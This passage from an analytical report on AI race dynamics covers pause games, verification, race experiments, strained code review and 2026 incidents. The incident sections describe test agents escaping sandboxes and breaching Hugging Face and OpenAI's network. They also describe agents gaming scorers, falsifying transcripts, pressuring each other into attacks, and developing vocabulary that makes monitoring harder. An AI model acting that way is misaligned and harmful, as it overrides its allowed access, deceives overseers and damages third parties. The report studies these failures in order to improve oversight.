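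The leader also has to know that it is this far ahead and be willing to give up some of its lead for safety. Its caution protects people less if the models of the developers behind it can cause a disaster too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both sides take fewer precautions when the loser can also cause a disaster, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, the state that is behind holds off using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or that it isn't very capable. If the rivals are bitter enemies, a wide gap may make the laggard more reckless.

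### What if leads don't last?

A developer that falls behind can copy its rivals' methods or build on open models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts expect espionage to make any national lead short-lived. If copying its rivals lets a developer recover half the ground it loses by pausing, it loses a net 4.75 points from a four-month delay at the faster pace, slightly less than it would have lost at the old pace without copying.

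Gan considers the extreme case of this idea, in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research creates, so they would all slow down to the pace of the common rule. In practice, releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too. But even partly weakening the contest has a large effect in the model. If a head start improves a company's odds only half as much, racing companies spend 8% of their compute on research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 49%.

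This works when the prize goes to whichever developer stays ahead. If the prize goes permanently to the first developer to reach some level of capability, copying only keeps the race close, and close races are the most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Companies also limit how far their methods spread, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's report.

### Can safety work keep up?

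If AI speeds up safety work by the same factor as capability research, a check that took four months takes 2.1 months, and the developer still loses 5 points by waiting for it. If checks become 1.3 times as fast while capability research becomes 1.9 times as fast, the developer loses 7.3 points by waiting. The objection holds if safety work speeds up at least as much as capability research, including on failures that have no benchmark. The experiments with automated safety researchers covered the easier case, in which agents had a score to improve.

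Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that face a shared disaster if their capabilities get ahead of a rising safety threshold. Racing is the only stable outcome when the threshold rises slowly, the danger is low, and the companies have little profit to lose. When these factors are higher, the companies can settle on a slower pace, and at still higher levels, racing is no longer stable. Faster safety research makes each model safer and can therefore also make restraint easier to sustain.

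Gan finds that companies respond to better safety research by speeding up, which offsets part of the benefit. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their original speed. But they put 61% of their compute into research instead of 50%, so the chance falls only to 66%. With larger improvements, speeding up cancels up to about a third of the reduction in risk. Better safety research still lowers the risk in these cases.

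### Pausing alone and pausing together

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows why pausing alone differs from pausing by agreement. Two equally capable developers compete for a prize worth 100, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. The chance of disaster is 40% if both carry on, 30% if only one pauses for four months, and 10% if both pause. If they make the same choice and avoid disaster, each has a 50% chance of winning.

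If only one pauses, the other gets a lead. Using the earlier example, this gives it a 60% chance of winning at the old pace of research and 68% at 1.9 times that pace. Its payoff at the old pace is then 0.7 × 60 = 42, and the developer that paused gets 0.7 × 40 = 28. The table shows what one developer can expect:

| | Rival carries on | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer carries on** | 30 | 42 at the old pace, 48 at the faster pace |
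| **Developer pauses** | 28 at the old pace, 22 at the faster pace | 45 |

At the old pace, each developer does best by copying the other. If they trusted each other, both could pause, and neither would want to break the arrangement, because carrying on would give it 42 instead of 45. Faster research turns this example into a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer now gets a higher payoff by carrying on, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 30, though both would prefer the 45 they could get by pausing together.

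Small changes in the assumptions would undo that result. If the chance of disaster with one developer pausing were 35% instead of 30%, breaking a joint pause would be worth only 44 at the faster pace, and the joint pause would hold. It would also hold if the race rewarded a lead in time, because speed wouldn't raise the chance of winning to 68%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the usual comparison to a prisoner's dilemma and invites readers to try their own estimates of the danger. Developers that disagree about the danger may believe they are playing different games.

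The table also helps explain why researchers disagree about unilateral pauses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company that credibly commits to going slower can get its rivals to slow down too. The table shows this effect at the old pace, where once one developer has committed to a pause, the other does better by joining in. At the faster pace, the other carries on, and the developer that paused drops from 30 to 22.

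In Gan's model, when one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow down too, but by less. They cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement that the company would get if the rule bound all three. A smaller slowdown could lead rivals to speed up if the prize for winning is small compared with what the companies would be worth anyway.

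The table also assumes that developers who pause together use the four months to make their models safer. If they learn nothing about safety in that time, delay in Gan's model only prolongs people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow research down.

### What verification has to achieve

At the faster pace, a joint pause will hold only if something makes cheating unattractive. Suppose a monitor catches a cheating developer with probability q, early enough for the other to resume work and make the race even again. Cheating is then worth 48 × (1 − q) + 30 × q, which is less than the 45 from keeping to the pause only if q is above one in six. Monitoring has to be better when a lead is more decisive. If a secret lead gave the cheater a 90% chance of winning, successful cheating would be worth 63, and q would have to be above about 55%.

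A monitor has to catch a cheater before the cheater's lead grows too large. In two months of secret work, the cheater gains 2.5 points at the old pace of research and 4.75 at the faster one. To keep the lead down to 2.5 points, the monitor would have to discover the work in about one month instead of two. AI that speeds up research therefore makes it harder to catch cheating in time, unless it also speeds up inspection.

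Monitors would need to look inside the companies, because public releases reveal a new model too late. Fudenberg and Koh find that a slower pace is harder to sustain if companies' internal capabilities stay hidden until release. Counting chips wouldn't be enough, since companies use the same chips to serve customers, study safety and build stronger models. If AI agents can improve a model's software without a large new training run, monitors would also have to know what those agents are working on. If a developer outside the agreement could catch up, the members would be in the same position as a developer pausing alone.

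Armstrong and colleagues warn that knowledge makes races more dangerous, which could be a reason not to share this information. But the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and can't respond to what a rival does later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies keep choosing, so each can react when it sees the other speed up. A monitor could try to keep the benefit of sharing and avoid the danger by confirming that each developer has kept to the agreed pace, without revealing how far ahead or behind it is.

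## Experiments on how people behave in a race

Game theory predicts what developers would do if they calculated their own interests correctly, but real people may take more or fewer risks than that. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment that tested this by having pairs of strangers play a version of the race with many rounds for small sums of money.

### The rules of the game

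Each participant ran a company racing one rival for "technological supremacy". The rules followed Han and colleagues' race, and an unsafe choice moved a company 1.5 steps instead of one. Neither player could see the other's choice until both had decided. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who took more steps won 100 points, and the players split the points if they tied.

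Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Here is how a short race might go:

| Round | A's choice | B's choice | A's points | B's points | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
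| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 6 |

If the race ends here, A wins by half a step and has 108.4 points. The maximum risk is 60% and A played unsafe in three of the five rounds, so it has a 36% chance of losing all its points. B keeps 6.6 points. If B had also played unsafe in round 5, the race would have ended in a tie, and B could have expected about 37 points after allowing for the risk.

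Over a race of average length, two players who always play safe earn 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe can expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10%, but 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. At the two higher risk levels, both players do much better if both play safe.

### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. These picks didn't predict how they played.

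The researchers added the 10% group after people didn't behave as the original model had predicted. Players in that group chose unsafe development 64% of the time. (One figure caption in the paper reverses the difference between the groups.) The difference is only just statistically significant, and it stops being significant in a regression that accounts for the players' backgrounds and for their playing in pairs. The groups also played on different dates and differed in makeup, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group.

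### Reacting to a rival and to falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other factors that correlated with unsafe play. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, leaving out the first round because participants had nothing to react to yet. Results from exploratory searches like this are more likely to be flukes than results that researchers predicted in advance.

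The table gives coefficients from logistic regressions, which estimate how the odds of an unsafe choice change with each factor. A positive coefficient means an unsafe choice becomes more likely. For example, a coefficient of 0.6 would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

| Regression | Rival played unsafe in the last round | Each step of lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | +0.863 (p < 0.001) | +0.106 (p < 0.1) |
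| Simple, with the player's first-round choice | +0.832 (p < 0.001) | +0.065 (not significant) |
| Full | +0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| Full, with the player's first-round choice | +0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered type, with a separate baseline for each pair | +0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

In every regression, people were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so. The link is much weaker in the last row, where it narrowly misses significance at the 5% level. That regression adjusts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, which may also remove part of the players' reactions to each other.

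The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. Being ahead is associated with significantly less unsafe play in only one of the five regressions, and the two simple regressions show the opposite association. Players usually got ahead by playing unsafe, so the simple regressions probably don't separate the effect of leading from the habits of the players who lead.

The full regressions are meant to separate the two by accounting for what both players did in the previous round. If both had played safe, being one step behind raises a 50% chance of unsafe play to about 57%. But in the estimates, players who had just played unsafe were slightly more likely to do so again if they were ahead. The claim in the paper's title that falling behind "drives" unsafe development is therefore too strong. One result at p = 0.048, found after trying several regressions, could easily be due to chance.

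People who played unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later, though this link too is no longer significant at the 5% level in the full regression. Even the full regression explains little of the variation in people's choices. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these links shows cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything both players did earlier.

### Earlier contest experiments

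People often take too much risk in contests, even when it hurts their own chances. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, set up tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of people played that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2020), in *Gambling in Risk-Taking Contests*, gave people a reason to keep a project going after it had started to lose money on average, and found excessive risk-taking in every condition they tested.

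*Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016) found that people take more risks when a smaller share of contestants can win. AI developers may therefore take more risks if one company stands to win most of the market than if several can do well.

What people know about their rivals also changes how they play. Eriksen and Kvaløy's participants took less risk when they weren't told what the winners had done, and also when there were fewer contestants. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016), in *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, found that the effect of competitive pay on risk-taking depends critically on whether people can see their peers' strategies and results. Fernández Domingos and Han showed players their rival's choices, earnings, risk and progress after every round. AI companies can see much less of what their rivals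 are doing, so they might react less strongly, or react to rumours.

Either the player who is ahead or the one who is behind may have reason to be reckless. Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck (2009) modelled an election between a stronger and a weaker candidate and tested it in the laboratory. The weaker candidate may "gamble for resurrection", because playing it safe means losing anyway. But in their theory the stronger candidate may also choose a risky programme, for example to make both sides campaign less aggressively. Neither pattern would be surprising in AI, so earlier research alone isn't enough to support the unstable result on falling behind.

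Fernández Domingos and Han have better support for their finding that participants reacted to a rival's last move. They note that people in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments commonly copy what the other player just did.

### Simulation games

Simulation games let participants negotiate, make threats or ask a government for help, which they can't do when their only choice is between two buttons. In Intelligence Rising, a facilitated tabletop exercise that began in 2018, participants play the United States, China or AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 of these games played over four years.

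The facilitators report that racing tends to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reach international agreements, but these don't always hold. Cybersecurity repeatedly proves important, and unexpected crises can change the course of a game. Gruetzemacher told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025) that race conditions are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. He added that safety can sometimes still get priority if players treat it as part of national security.

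These games are useful for finding possibilities that a model has left out, but they are weaker evidence about how often anything happens. Nobody randomly assigned some groups to a faster race and compared them with the rest. The lessons are the impressions of the people who ran the games, and the designers decided in advance how AI progress works. Axios also reported that the game's makers could not keep up with the changes in AI.

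A single ruling can also decide the result. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) examines rulings in a related kind of exercise, where a player proposes an action and argues for it. An adjudicator sets a difficulty and a bonus or penalty, and the action succeeds if a 20-sided die roll plus the adjustment reaches the difficulty. If the difficulty is 11, an action succeeds half the time with no adjustment and 65% of the time with a bonus of 3. The paper re-examines one such exercise, whose four published findings each came from a single event in the game.

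Replaying the game with one ruling changed doesn't solve this problem, because players face a different world and make different moves. *Thumb on the scale* prevents the moves from changing by giving players a fixed script. This makes the rulings comparable but removes the human reactions that someone studying a race would want to see.

### What carries over to companies

Every participant in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had a rival, and the researchers varied only the maximum risk. Because there was no group without competition to compare with, the experiment can show how people behaved in a race, but not whether competition made anyone less safe.

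The stakes were also small. Players received a flat £2 for about 20 minutes, plus £2 if they won, and had two minutes for each decision. People may gamble more freely with so little to lose. But a company has far more to gain by winning, which could tempt it to take risks that nobody would take for £2. Its staff, investors and regulators may also object to those risks. Nobody knows whether these differences would make companies take more or fewer risks than the players did.

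A more serious problem is that players in the game could escape a setback by losing. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays unsafe, a player who starts with one safe round and then copies the rival stays half a step behind, never faces the risk and can expect 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 for playing unsafe from the start. A company that came second in a race to build dangerous AI would have no such protection if the winner's system caused a catastrophe, and neither would the public. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt others, but they might also be less careful if most of the harm fell on someone else.

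The race also never sped up. An unsafe choice was worth 1.5 steps in every round, and progress in one round didn't make the next any faster. The experiment is some evidence that one company's shortcut makes its rivals more likely to take shortcuts, but it didn't test whether that reaction gets stronger when AI speeds up research.

### An experiment on the feedback loop

To test the loop, researchers would need to vary competition and acceleration separately. They could randomly assign people either to race a rival or to work alone towards a fixed target, and either to develop technology at a constant speed or at a speed that rises as they automate. In each round, players would divide their effort between building, automating and checking. Checking would lower the chance of a disaster that took money from every player and from a bystander who had no say.

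The main result would be how much effort people put into checking. Suppose acceleration cut it from 50% to 45% among people working alone, and from 40% to 25% among people with a rival. Acceleration would then have reduced checking by 5 percentage points without competition and by 15 with it, so competition would account for the additional 10 points. If checking fell by the same amount in both groups, acceleration would be making people less careful without making competitive pressure harder to resist.

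Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. Some pairs could be given the speeds that other pairs reached by automating, but no choice about automation. If they checked as little as the pairs that automated, the likely cause would be speed rather than automation taking effort away from checking. Other participants could play against a computer after being told that it plays unsafe in randomly chosen rounds. That would show whether a rival's shortcut causes people to take one, which Fernández Domingos and Han's data can't establish.

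The study would have to be large. Suppose competition changed the effect of acceleration by a third of a standard deviation, about the size of the gap between the 10% group and the others in Fernández Domingos and Han's data. Researchers would need roughly 290 games in each of the four main groups, or about 1,700 people in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting this change. AI players would be cheaper but are poor substitutes for people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, frontier language models played the original race and followed more extreme strategies than people did.

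## Incidents and the limits of human review

A frontier developer can end up unsafe without choosing to, because its staff haven't noticed what its models are doing. In laboratory experiments that simulate a race, by contrast, players click a button to choose between safe and unsafe development.

Human review could fail in several ways. Models may produce more work than people can read, and the AI systems that help review it may share the blind spots of the models that produced it. Agents may run in large groups with nobody watching. Their written reasoning may become too hard to follow, and a flaw that reviewers miss may carry over into the next model. Researchers have measured the strain on reviewers, and OpenAI has had a serious accident with unattended agents. There is less evidence on shared blind spots and unreadable reasoning, and the idea that flaws build up from one model to the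 next still rests mostly on argument.

### More code than people can read

Some of the most detailed measurements of review come from an ordinary software company. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 of its developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reads before it goes in.)

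By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests per person as in early 2025. The total had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Review changed like this:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
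| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

If the shares and the growth in volume cover the same period, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comments. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while such approvals doubled.

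He and colleagues looked for a drop in quality and found none. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers didn't seem to submit extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These results are somewhat reassuring about sudden failures, but the measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. They might miss more at an AI developer. Customers complain if a customer-support product breaks, whereas a bug in training code may only make a model behave slightly differently, and nobody may trace that change back to the bug.

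Code in open-source AI projects also receives less human review than it used to. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared pull requests from early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026 at 224 organisations. The amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 rate on pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% on the others.

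Those two changes are consistent with each other, because if reviewers write as many comments as before and the amount of code nearly triples, comments per line fall to about 35% of the old rate. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as ever but spreading their attention over much more code, which would match the steady three commented reviews a month at He and colleagues' company. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, though, because good code needs fewer of them. For most contributors, the share of pull requests that got any human review did not fall much. The share was much lower for accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter. People reviewed about half of those changes in early 2024 and later 30 to 40% or less, depending on which projects are counted.

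No frontier developer has published a measure of how well its staff understand what their agents produce, according to Bodkin and colleagues. The companies have made statements instead. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026), Anthropic reported that code per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic was launching an automated reviewer at the time, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but it later repeated the point in its report on its own acceleration.

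Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, quoted in Bodkin et al., wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore" and that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of work that models drive. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are anecdotes, and people with strong feelings are the most likely to post them.

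Some experimental evidence supports the worry about lost understanding. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, developers who learned a new programming library with AI help did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. Reviewers need these skills, so review could get worse even if a company gave it as many hours as before.

### Models checking models

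The obvious remedy is to have AI review the code. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had already got past the company's existing checks, so the reviewer would have added to what people and tests were catching. But about two thirds would still have got through, and Anthropic calculated the figure from bugs it already knew about.

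The estimate also provides little evidence about how well Claude reviews code written by Claude. Anthropic attributes the bugs to its engineers and writes that Claude now catches mistakes they missed, so the estimate mostly measures how well AI reviews human work. But Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and a model might be worse at spotting errors that it would have made itself.

Suppose one automated reviewer catches a third of bugs. Adding a second that also catches a third, with misses unrelated to the first's, would raise the total to 56%. If the second had exactly the same blind spots, the total would stay at a third, however many copies the company ran. Real reviewers fall between these cases, and a company that gets all its reviewers from one family of models could easily overestimate its protection.

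Some evidence counts against the strongest version of this worry. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI agent wrote a research paper and another copy of the same model reviewed it. The reviewer raised many of the objections that human experts raised later. The authoring agent responded by adding caveats instead of redoing the experiments, so the weakest step in that case was the response to the review.

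### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The paper treats oversight capacity separately, because a company can have reviewers and monitoring tools without using them.

Suppose a team produces 900 changes a week and each takes 20 minutes to check, for a total of 300 hours. If its reviewers have 280 hours available but spend only 240 of them on review, the team falls 60 hours short. Of that shortfall, 20 hours exceed the reviewers' capacity and 40 went to other work. If agents then double the number of changes, the team needs 600 hours of review and the shortfall grows to 360. An automated reviewer that handled half of the changes would bring the shortfall back to 60 hours, if it was as reliable as a person.

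Automation can also narrow the gap. It gives researchers time that they could spend on oversight, and agents leave detailed logs of their work. A company can also monitor agents continuously, in a way that employees would never accept for themselves. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may use the time they save to advance capabilities instead, which would increase the need for oversight. Competition could make this more likely, because a company that fears falling behind will be tempted to use the time to move faster.

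Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators of automation and its effects. These six bear most directly on the oversight gap:

| Indicator | What the company would record | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of safeguards | How often they catch an AI system told to sabotage research | Doesn't show whether a model would try this without being told |
| AI in major decisions | How far AI shaped choices such as launching a training run, and what oversight it had | Staff may understate AI's role |
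| Researchers' time | Time spent reviewing AI output and on other work | Time spent isn't the same as attention |
| Defect reviews | How much AI-produced work has defects, how much oversight it had, and when someone found the problem | Misses defects that nobody finds |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to undermine real research work | Misses attempts that the AI system hides |
| Permission lists | What agents may do without human approval | Shows what agents may do, not what they do |

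The defect reviews come closest to measuring the gap directly, but they would be easy to misread. If staff review the riskiest changes most carefully, those changes may still have more defects than the unreviewed ones, and review will seem useless. A company could avoid this by choosing some changes at random for a thorough review.

None of these indicators has a defined level at which a company should stop. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose "comprehension audits", in which independent experts pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, the company would have to hold back any release that depends on the work until they can. If staff would fail a quarter of these audits, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. If staff would fail only 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits.

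The proposed audits are attractive because they test understanding directly, but nobody has yet tried them at a frontier developer. Passing one would show that people understood the work, but not that the work was safe. Bodkin and colleagues accept that companies might weaken the audits to keep up with rivals, and think the best protection would be outside rules that bind every company.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

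In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work on isolated virtual computers and find weaknesses in test software. Instead, hundreds of them joined forces, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence of events:

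| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal service |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team sees both this and the messages |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload the service and cause an outage. Security staff start to respond and later rebuild it, which happens to wipe the messages |
| 8 July | With testing under way again, agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
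| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13–19 July | Agents work their way into OpenAI's own network and gain full control of a research cluster |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the connection with Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had publicly reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and heard that they had already been revoked.

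*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found the message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack. One person spending 30 seconds on each item would need almost 15 working weeks to read it all. The investigators sorted the messages with a classifier, which had particular trouble distinguishing attempts to trick the scoring system from attempts to tamper with logs.

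Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Staff who responded to the outage in early July treated it as a security problem in one service, and the leaders of that response didn't know how significant the agents' communication was.

OpenAI also misjudged how its models would behave when stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. According to Wijk and colleagues, they looked for ways to cheat and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents were wrong about the scoring, so the attack didn't improve their results.

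OpenAI had also left off many of the protections it uses in its products. It later found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and controls could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often the same models would behave this way when customers use them, but a better guide to internal testing, where companies often remove safeguards to find out what a model can do.

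The agents were also bad at restraining each other. One recognised that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack soon joined in. AI systems that supervise each other may be vulnerable to similar pressure, although a reviewer that can't exchange messages with the agents it checks would be harder to recruit.

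### Reading an agent's reasoning

OpenAI believes it could have caught the agents in time by monitoring their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Its monitors covered many of its training runs but not these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

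The estimate also depends on agents continuing to describe what they are doing in a form that others can follow, as they often did in July. Several wrote that the attack was unauthorised or unethical, and some of those carried on anyway. But the agents also developed their own vocabulary, such as "poisoned" for an agent that had already obtained its answer by cheating. OpenAI has also reported that its model's reasoning became harder to monitor. This matters more now that the company requires such monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or tests.

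Even readable records can be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the record, so that it showed a different action from the one taken. The changes were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, they were aimed at fooling the automated scorer, not people. The agents' reasoning about the falsification was often completely explicit. A model that also learned to hide its reasoning would be much harder to catch, but the study found little sign of that.

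### Flaws that reach the next model

A flaw in research code can outlive the project it came from. Bodkin and colleagues argue that if the flaw affects a trained model, the developer may never discover it, or may have to retrain the model to remove it. Anthropic notes that today's models are occasionally misaligned, and warns that this could become more common and less understood as models build their successors.

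Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of tasks. If that rate is multiplied by 1.5 with each generation, it reaches 58% after ten generations. If developers catch enough of the misbehavior to cut the rate by 20% each generation, it falls to about 0.1%. The outcome depends on the multiplier, and these values are only illustrations. Anthropic also considers the opposite outcome, in which models become good enough at research to solve alignment problems that people haven't.

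OpenAI's investigation is some evidence for the early part of this argument. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed parts of the system they weren't supposed to touch. Training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to do the same in the July tests. A flaw in training can thus affect the finished model's behaviour before anyone understands the flaw. This is different from a model passing its own flaw to a successor it helped to build.

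### Failures at Anthropic and a second escape at OpenAI

Anthropic had similar trouble with its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. The earliest of these evaluations took place in April, at least three months before the public disclosure.

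The evaluations were misconfigured. Anthropic had evidently misjudged how well they were isolated from the outside world, and a model told to attack a practice target can do damage if the target is real. At OpenAI, by contrast, the agents understood that they were departing from their task. Better alignment might not have prevented Anthropic's failure, but a person checking the setup might have.

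On 20 September, an OpenAI agent again got around internet restrictions, this time during a training run, and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the incident within days, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company then paused other work with its most capable models.

OpenAI reacted faster than it had in May. But an agent still found a way past the network controls that the company had spent part of the summer tightening. OpenAI seems to have overestimated how complete its repairs were. A developer that closes the routes its agents used last time may not learn about another route until an agent uses it.

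### Haste, automation or ordinary mistakes?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic blames competition for these incidents. OpenAI cites misaligned behaviour, missing safeguards in internal tests and a weak response to early warnings. It concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Anthropic cites misconfiguration. A company has little reason to volunteer that it was rushing, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

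Some of the facts are consistent with haste. OpenAI resumed the tests within days of the July outage, before it understood how agents were communicating and getting out. It had effective monitors but hadn't extended them to these tests. When it later strengthened its safeguards, it reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". This shows that caution slows research, as assumed in the race models, but not that fear of rivals made OpenAI accept the risk in the first place.

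These mistakes could all happen at a company with no rivals too. Teams fail to pass on warnings, and engineers trust barriers with undiscovered flaws. Evaluators have good reason to test a model without its usual safeguards, since they want to know what it could do if misused.

The connection to AI R&D automation is also indirect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be solving hacking exercises, not doing AI research, and OpenAI doesn't trace the breach to AI-written code. But automated research may soon be run much like those tests. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a stage of adoption in which hundreds to thousands of agents run, most of them started by Claude, and people step in only when something seems wrong. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as saying Anthropic is one step short of that stage. The July incident is good evidence that this way of working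 can fail badly, but only weak evidence that automated research has already caused such a failure.

OpenAI had time to react, since about six and a half weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the breach, but it had no process for getting the warning to someone who could stop the work. Once the agents had rebuilt their message board, however, they got into Hugging Face in only about three days. A company that passes on warnings slowly may cope while each step of development takes months, but it will miss more problems as the steps get shorter.

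An outside investigation could reveal more about the cause, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the first investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important that they hadn't disclosed. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

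Those questions concern the models and the planned fixes. To find out whether competition was involved, investigators would also have to ask who decided to restart the tests in July, what deadline they were working to, and whether anyone had asked for more time.

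## What companies did when speed and safety conflicted

Companies' decisions are better evidence of competitive pressure than the investigations into the 2026 accidents, which don't show whether fear of rivals played a part. The decisions show what a developer gave up, and sometimes the developer explains why. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and gave its competitors as a reason. Over the following months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta stopped or delayed some work on safety grounds. The training pauses lasted only weeks, and they came after agents had escaped from test environments.

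### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

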